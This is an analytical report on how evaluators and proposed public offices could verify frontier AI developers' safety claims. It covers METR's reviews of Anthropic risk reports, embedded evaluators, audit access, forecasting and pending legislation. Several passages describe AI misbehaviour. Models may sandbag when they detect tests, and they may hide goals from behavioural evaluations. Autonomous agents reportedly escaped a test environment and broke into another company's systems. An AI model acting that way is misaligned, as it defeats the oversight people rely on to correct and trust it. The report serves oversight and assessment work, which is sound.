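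Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary use and compare the results with what customers report. They can also give a model a little extra training on similar tasks. If its score rises by more than such brief training would normally explain, it may have been performing below its ability. None of these methods is conclusive, so a developer's claim that its model cannot do something deserves less confidence if the model often detects that it is being tested.

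### Testing and estimating

Most of this work is product testing. AISI's staff on Zero Energy ran a nearly finished product and counted the successes, which is much closer to the job of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office than to that of its cost analysts. They didn't need their own estimate of how good GPT-6.2 Astra ought to be. But the testing office has much more authority than either institute. A major weapon can't go into full production until the office has reported, while a developer can release a model in the United States or Britain without showing it to either of them. Several bills in Congress would change that.

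Testers rely on estimates when they summarise results or make predictions. CAISI's figure of eight months is an estimate that depends on the choice and weighting of tests. AISI estimates how fast models' cyber abilities are growing by tracking the longest tasks they complete reliably, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Newer models then exceeded AISI's earlier projections.

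AISI learned within months that its forecast was too low, whereas the Pentagon's cost team waited years to learn that its estimate for Sentinel was too low. Feedback as fast as AISI's can help a tester improve quickly if it publishes its forecasts before the results come in.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Some claims about what models can do depend almost entirely on estimates. The most important is probably that AI is already accelerating AI research. If it is, future models could arrive much sooner than past trends suggest, and governments would have less time to prepare. No test can settle the claim directly, because nobody can rerun the past year at the same laboratory without AI.

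The public estimates conflict. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The following month, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. That estimate was the main reason the group moved its forecasts much earlier. Every contributor to the update now expects AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow down.

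Then, in an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). This may be a reversal of the October report, but the two statements can both be true.

Suppose research gets harder each year because people find the easy improvements first, and that without AI the same staff would have made 30% less progress this year than last. If AI made them 43% more productive, the two effects would cancel out (0.7 × 1.43 ≈ 1). The capability index would rise at its usual rate, so the lab could report that progress had not sped up. Its chief could also say that AI had made a major difference, because progress would have slowed without it.

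Faster coding speeds up only part of a research project. If coding takes up 30% of the project's time and AI makes it five times faster, while the other 70% stays the same, the project takes 76% as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Someone who measured only the coding would report a fivefold speed-up. The time spent waiting for experiments to run may not shrink at all unless the lab buys more chips.

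Asking researchers how much time they save is a poor substitute for measuring it. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who used AI on some tasks and not on others. Afterwards they thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Models are far better now, so this result can't be used to estimate AI's effect today, but people may still overestimate or underestimate that effect.

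Each source also has something to gain. A developer may want investors to think that its research is accelerating and regulators to think that it isn't. The AI Futures Project is known for predicting rapid progress, and as an outsider it has to infer what a laboratory could measure. An assessment office would start by making everyone use the same definition, such as how much longer last quarter's research would have taken without AI. It could then ask several developers to randomly assign a sample of projects to teams with or without the newest models, and to share how long each project took. Some teams would lose their best tools for a few weeks, so developers are unlikely to volunteer. Without such a trial, the office would need evaluators inside the companies to see how researchers spend their time.

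## Checking claims that a model is safe to deploy

A developer that calls a model safe to deploy is making several claims at once, about what the model can do, how reliably its safeguards work, and whether anyone is monitoring its use. A model that can break into a hardened network may still be safe to release if its safeguards reliably make it refuse, and a weaker model can be dangerous if its safeguards fail and nobody is monitoring its use. Outsiders can check some of these claims much better than others.

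### The parts of a safety-readiness claim

Suppose a developer announces that the risk of its new model helping someone build a biological weapon is acceptably low. To defend that statement, it has to make four more specific ones:

| Part of the claim | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of harm | The chance of the model contributing to a deadly attack this year is below 1 in 10,000 | Whether the evidence supports the figure, and how earlier forecasts turned out |
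| Judgement about safeguards | The filters block 99% of dangerous requests | How often skilled testers get past them |
| Statement about company practice | The filters run on all customer traffic | Settings, logs and what employees say |
| Decision on acceptable risk | The remaining risk is worth taking | Whether the developer kept to a limit it had set in advance |

The statement about company practice is the easiest to verify because it concerns facts that already exist. The judgement about safeguards depends on it. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in tests gives little protection if it is off for some customers, since attackers will look for the gap. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page document, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic had not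 noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

Forecasts of harm are harder to check because nobody can observe a probability. An outsider can look for missing evidence or bad reasoning, but two careful people may still give different probabilities.

How much risk to accept is a value judgement. People who agree that the chance of a deadly attack is 1 in 10,000 can disagree about whether faster medical research is worth that risk, especially as most of the potential victims never agreed to it. An evaluator has no special authority on that question, but can notice if a developer relaxes its risk limit after seeing the results.

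### METR's review of a risk report

METR, the nonprofit that ran the trial of programmers' productivity, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. METR's later *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists its disagreements with Anthropic one by one, much as two cost teams would in a reconciliation.

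In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers. The model scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

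METR received the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions for an earlier review. METR could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The work took about seven weeks, from early March to late April.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was one in a million would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

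Five of the 16 employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

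METR saw only summaries of these follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if any of the other 11 had misread the question. The follow-up could therefore correct only answers that overstated the risk. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

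METR also had doubts about the logic. A model could greatly speed up AI research without replacing every researcher, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without explaining why models would automate it before, say, biology.

METR graded each disagreement as minor, significant or critical, with "critical" meaning likely to change the report's main conclusion. It found no critical disagreements and agreed that the risk was very low. But it wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It based its agreement mostly on its own test results and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

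An office that has to decide before release could not use that evidence. The uneventful months came after Anthropic released the model, so a reviewer with that deadline would have had to demand much more from the company or withhold its agreement.

The review's immediate effect was small. METR published a second version that accounted for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make and dropped two objections, including the one about the miscount. It kept its objections to the survey's design. METR recommended asking more people, using neutral wording and adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%.

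METR returned to the subject in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

One disagreement was about how to describe how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.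 The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but only someone who had read both versions could see how close the estimate was to two.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a safety group would want one. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release, but a model can do damage earlier, while the company is training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model.

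In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

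In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise. In that month's White House Accord, both companies also pledged to use outside assessors.

Anthropic began by bringing in independent evaluators from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff have moved into the company, which cannot veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

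OpenAI announced agreements with four groups a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which between them will examine the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The published terms for two of the groups are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
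|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from the company's models and practices | Whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Limited by agreed rules, with approved staff contacts | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts |
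| Publication | No veto, but some required redactions | Public reports, with a right to explain the limits of the work | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will study training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about its terms. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

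Critics quickly pointed out that this was not what Altman had promised, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

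These limits probably matter more for Apollo's work than for Transluce's. Transluce is reviewing a defined set of tests, and can probably do much of that using only the tests and transcripts. Apollo is looking for behaviour that OpenAI may not know about, so a chance remark from an engineer could be more useful than many more transcripts. But engineers may decide not to approach Apollo if they know that OpenAI will hear about the conversation.

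The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is also awkward, because outsiders know least about those models. Transluce can examine at least one of them and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on the findings, but the public won't see them.

### Disputes over secrecy and independence

METR then examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, on which public estimates conflict. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

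A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In its reply of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company refused to give the committee the full report because the missing information could help other developers move faster. The letter summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agrees, and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

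Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence is plausible, as Guetlein's was for Golden Dome, but it is a weaker reason for withholding it from every public official, since governments routinely handle commercial secrets. Anyone outside the two organisations must rely on METR's judgement of how well the redacted evidence supports its conclusions.

Earlier reviews took place on stricter terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it did not remove anything. The same was true of METR's spring review, but even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers may soften their criticism. METR was allowed to say throughout the spring that it was working on a review, so people would at least have noticed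 if it had never appeared.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

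METR's record gives some reason to trust it. METR publicly corrected Anthropic's survey result and objected to the wording of "not yet by a factor of 2". But it has also agreed each time that the overall risk was low or very low. The risk may really have been low, or METR's staff may think much as Anthropic's do, and readers cannot tell which from the published reviews.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR, by contrast, depends on a voluntary agreement with Anthropic. The Pentagon's testing office lost its analysts within days when a contract ended.

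### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that the public would know how much confidence an audit deserves. An "audited" label would mean little if it covered both a six-week review of selected tests and a long investigation of a whole company. The level describes how strong the audit is, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a model is dangerous.

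At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for all frontier AI and describes it as the highest standard in practice at the time. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the organisation as a whole. At AAL-3 they would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

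On the AAL scale, Transluce's pilot looks closest to AAL-1, and METR's work inside Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2. Even METR's team cannot rule out that the company has hidden something important.

The proposal also includes expiry conditions, which would suit AI better than a dated certificate. Auditors would list the assumptions behind an audit, and the audit would lapse when one stopped being true, for example when the developer changed the model. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work.

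Several of the paper's 40-odd contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain from a larger market for audits. They also know better than most people what current audits miss, and their criticism of current practice does little to promote it.

### Whether tests of behaviour can verify safety

More access to a company doesn't help if the tests can't show whether its model is safe to deploy. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that current tests can't show this for the most serious risks.

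Seth and Sankarapu count at least 13 jurisdictions that have introduced or strengthened 17 laws, guidelines and other instruments since 2019. Many of these assume that someone can show that a model lacks a dangerous property, such as a hidden goal. One reply is that the laws often demand less than this. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company may comply by assessing itself and filing documents, but they object to people then treating those documents as evidence about the model.

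If a model always recognises when it is being tested and hides a goal each time, it produces the same results as a model with no hidden goal, so a clean record cannot distinguish them. But a model that hides its goal imperfectly will sometimes reveal it during testing.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and runs 20 tests in which such a model would misbehave unless it recognised the test. If it recognises each test 90% of the time, it has a 12% chance of passing all 20 (0.9²⁰). If the model passes them all, the assessor should lower the estimate from 10% to about 1.3%. With a recognition rate of 99%, the estimate falls only to 8.3%, and with a rate of 100% it stays at 10%. The assessor rarely knows this rate. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but a model that recognises one test may well recognise others like it.

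Seth and Sankarapu therefore want evidence from inside the model. They cite research on linear probes, simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. However, if only one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 97% of them will raise about ten false alarms for every deceptive response it catches. Probes also learn from known examples of deception, and a hidden goal might look different. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

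They also argue that outsiders lack the access to use such methods, since probes need a model's internal activations. The autumn agreements have only partly changed this. Transluce can read a model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, but that text is the model's own output and could be misleading. Goodfire specialises in the inner workings of models, so its pilot may show whether OpenAI will allow deeper inspection.

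Finally, they expect the problem to persist because behavioural tests are quick and cheap, and companies and governments are in a hurry to compete. They do not claim to have proved this. The growth of embedded evaluation since May is some evidence that public pressure can counteract these incentives.

Their argument refutes any claim that tests have proved a model has no hidden goals. It is weaker against Anthropic's claim, which is that the risk is low. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure bias, and they propose modest changes for the harder cases. Laws would limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and voluntary agreements would add probes, comparisons of models before and after training, and experiments that alter a model's internal activity.

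They also call an assurance "fragile" if outsiders cannot reproduce it or if it goes further than its evidence. Anthropic's survey was fragile because a chance below 50% is not very low. METR's redacted assessment may well be right, but it is fragile because nobody else can repeat it.

### How much access an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for more access and developers usually resist, but few people have measured what the access is worth. Goyal and colleagues did so by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each one could see into a model, how many queries it could make and how large it was, using size as a stand-in for computing power. They then compared the results on three tasks:

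| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and compute |
| Detect a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the model's internals, especially its early layers |
| Detect lies | Four large language models | Access to one hidden layer, with modest gains from queries and compute |

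On some tasks, an auditor can make up for a lack of one resource with more of another. For example, a company that refuses to let a fairness auditor inspect its model's internals could allow more queries instead. The extra queries would be a poor substitute if the auditor suspected the company of manipulating the answers.

For lie detection, some access to the model's internals helped a lot, and deeper access added little. For kinds of lies that the simulated auditor had not trained on, more access did not always improve the results, though more compute still did. An assessor looking for an unknown form of deception faces this harder task, and should be cautious about promises that full access will find it.

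The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs each, so the exact trade-offs may not apply to a frontier model. A cleverer auditor might do better with the same resources. Still, the study shows that an agreement on "employee-like access" is incomplete unless it specifies how many queries evaluators can run and how much computing power they get.

### Estimating risk without a common unit

Two cost teams can reconcile their estimates because both use dollars. Harms from AI could include deaths, stolen data and loss of control over a model, and there is no neutral way to add these up. To convert them into money, someone would have to choose a price for a life or a stolen database, and that choice could determine the result.

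Developers often describe risk in words to avoid putting a number on it. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Without numbers, a second team cannot tell whether it disagrees with the company about the danger or about the meaning of "low".

An assessor can learn more by estimating the probability of one precisely defined event, such as an attack in which the model gave significant help and at least 100 people died. Suppose the developer expects 20 serious attempts to misuse its model this year, thinks 1% will get past the safeguards, and gives each of those a 0.1% chance of ending in such an attack. Its estimate of the total risk is about 20 × 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 5,000. If an independent team agrees on everything except the safeguards and thinks 10% of attempts will get through, its estimate is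 1 in 500. The estimates differ only because the teams disagree about how often the safeguards fail, and they can narrow that disagreement by testing the safeguards together.

Nobody can check the 0.1% figure in the same way, because there have been few AI disasters and none of the kind that most worries the developers. Assessors have to use evidence from other fields, such as the history of attempted biological attacks, and estimate how much an AI model changes the odds.

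Safety assessments also lack an equivalent of a weapon's final cost, which shows which team's estimate was closer. A year without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one, so an overly optimistic assessor could be wrong for a long time before anyone found out.

### Scoring forecasts on near misses

Published forecasts could partly allow safety claims to be checked against outcomes, as cost estimates are checked against final bills. Before each quarter, the developer and an independent assessor would both publish probabilities for a list of defined events, and a third party would score them afterwards. One common scoring method is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower scores are better. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 1% probability scores 4.6, and one who gave it 0.01% scores 9.2. If it doesn't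 occur, they score 0.01 and 0.0001, so the forecaster who gave the lower probability scores slightly better in every quarter without a disaster.

The list therefore needs events that happen often enough to expose overconfidence. The obvious candidates are near misses, such as a safeguard staying off for more than a week or a model escaping from a test environment. Anthropic's classifier gap and the Hugging Face break-in would both have counted.

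If a developer makes 40 such forecasts in a year and gives each event a 5% chance, it should expect about two of the events to happen. If six happen, either the developer was unlucky or its forecasts were too low. If the events are independent, an accurate forecaster would see six or more only about 1.4% of the time, so an assessor would have good reason to distrust the developer's other probabilities too.

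The scoring could easily discourage developers from looking for faults and reporting them. A developer that searches hard will find more near misses than one that doesn't, and it will have a worse record if it reports them. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. An AI scheme could also penalise a fault mainly for how long it lasted, so that a gap found in a week would carry a much smaller penalty than one found after eleven months. Embedded evaluators could check a random sample of systems for unreported faults.

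Good near-miss forecasts would still leave the most important number, the annual risk of disaster, uncertain. If a developer has ten near misses a year, that risk is about 1% if one in 1,000 near misses turns into a disaster, and about 40% if one in 20 does. Two forecasters could both predict the ten near misses perfectly and still disagree about which rate is right.

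## What an AI assessment office would need, and what laws and bills provide

METR, Apollo Research and CAISI work with AI developers by agreement, so a developer that dislikes their findings can stop cooperating. A public assessment office would need its own legal powers and funding. The record of the older offices suggests six features its founders would have to get right.

### Six design features

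An office's independence depends heavily on who can appoint and dismiss its head. GAO's head has a single 15-year term, whereas Hegseth could replace the acting head of the Pentagon's testing office immediately.

The office's source of funding also matters. A company that pays its own auditor can hire a more lenient one next year. An office that relies on annual funding from Congress can lose it, as GAO nearly did in 2025. A levy on developers at a rate fixed in law would reduce both risks, though Congress could still repeal it.

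An AI office would also need the power to demand records from private companies. CBO has a right to Pentagon data but cannot enforce it, and did not get a briefing on Golden Dome. The power should cover cloud providers as well as developers. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee advanced chips and cloud services as well as frontier models.

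Access is of little use if staff don't understand what they see, as CAPE's inexperience with construction showed on Sentinel. An AI office would need people who can run a difficult evaluation, read training logs and notice when a developer's explanation doesn't make sense.

A duty to publish lets outsiders judge both the office and the developer. The law could require the office to publish the main conclusion and estimates from every assessment, and to share anything that must stay secret with members of Congress in confidence.

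Finally, the law should say what happens when the office and the developer disagree. Pentagon officials can overrule an independent cost estimate, which is reasonable because they are accountable for the decision and the analysts are not. For AI, Congress could add a requirement that any official who allows a release despite the office's higher estimate of the risk explain in writing which of the office's assumptions were wrong.

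### What is in force and what Congress is considering

Congress has not passed any of the three main frontier AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the White House accord, California's law, a draft bill from Anthropic, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

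| Arrangement | Public body in charge | Who examines the developer | What a bad finding can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A White House task force | Auditors the company hires | Nothing that the law requires |
| FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | An order blocking the model |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private verifiers | No approval, so no release |
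| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department, partly through CAISI | Government evaluators inside the company | An order blocking the model |
| California's SB 53 | Emergency services office and attorney general | Mostly the developer itself | Fines, but only for breaking the law's rules |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | An order blocking the model, if the risk is imminent |
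| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Penalties or a temporary halt, which a court must review |

Of the federal arrangements, only the accord is already operating. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised. By December 31, 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

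These promises are voluntary, and the accord does not require the audits to be independent or set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review of a few tests. Two weeks before the companies signed, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently".

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July version gives more detail on how private verifiers might work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would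 have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier, a private firm that the developer had hired, would therefore have to judge whether faster medical research, for example, was worth some chance of mass deaths. That judgement is more political than technical, and it would be better for the verifier to estimate the risk and leave the decision to an accountable official.

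The July text gives verifiers a good reason not to be too lenient. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short, unless the verifier had recommended an adequate fix and the developer had ignored it. CAPE's analysts face no comparable penalty when their estimates are too low. But a verifier could protect its licence by listing every conceivable fault, and developers would then have trouble telling which ones mattered.

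Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on private verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A slow or undecided regulator would therefore hold up a release, whereas the release would go ahead if the government had to act to block it.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and it comes closest to creating a public assessment office. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before anyone, including the company's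 own staff, used them. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold before the evaluators started work.

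### The state laws

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a developer that follows its published plan and truthfully reports a high risk has not broken it.

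*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. So far the law relies much more on trusting companies than on checking them. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for better policies later.

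New York and Illinois followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. Such an office could eventually do its own assessments if the legislature gave it the money and the access.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 federal draft that included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI development. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from newly requiring developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws, so a state could require audits even if Congress did not.

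### Who pays the evaluators

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and developers could pay them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes the condition that payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This condition would stop a developer from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still soften its findings to win next year's contract.

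The draft would also let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Requiring the risk to be imminent is a particular problem for an assessment office, because its most useful warnings would come before that point.

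ARI would address the incentives more directly by having developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. It would also cap the share of revenue that a verifier could earn from any one developer. The cap would have to be fairly loose at first, because with five frontier developers, a verifier that worked equally for all of them and had no other income would get 20% of its revenue from each.

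The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. Like ARI's fund, it would stop a developer from withholding payment from an evaluator who criticizes it. But neither would fully protect evaluators if the developer could still choose which ones to hire.

### The nearest proposal to a competing estimate

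The bills in Congress mainly provide for testing, auditing and approval. ARI's blueprint is closer to how CAPE works, because it would eventually have two teams examine the same developer. Government staff would do all the examinations at first. If enough good private verifiers emerged, the developer would choose one for each type of risk, and the government would examine the same risk separately. Later, the government could assign a second private verifier instead of doing the work itself.

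A large difference between the two results would prompt a review and possibly another examination of the developer. A verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The government would always conduct some examinations itself, partly so it could reproduce the verifiers' work.

This has most of the elements of a reconciliation, but the two teams would mainly be checking whether the developer had followed its own published plan. They could both answer "yes" while holding very different views of how likely a disaster was. To reveal that disagreement, each team would have to estimate the probability of the same defined event before seeing the other's figure, and then they would have to reconcile their estimates.

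Another proposal in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop new models, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. If CAISI also estimated how much AI was speeding up each company's research, officials could compare its estimates with the companies' figures. Under ARI's blueprint, quarterly reports would provide some of the data, such as the share of computing power that developers devote to autonomous research.

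### Getting records from a private developer

A government program has to disclose its financial records because it spends public money. The Secretary of Defense can order a program office to give CAPE its data, and a company that sells the Pentagon a missile without competition normally has to certify its cost data as a condition of the contract. A frontier developer trains its models largely with private money, so an assessment office would need a specific legal basis for demanding its data.

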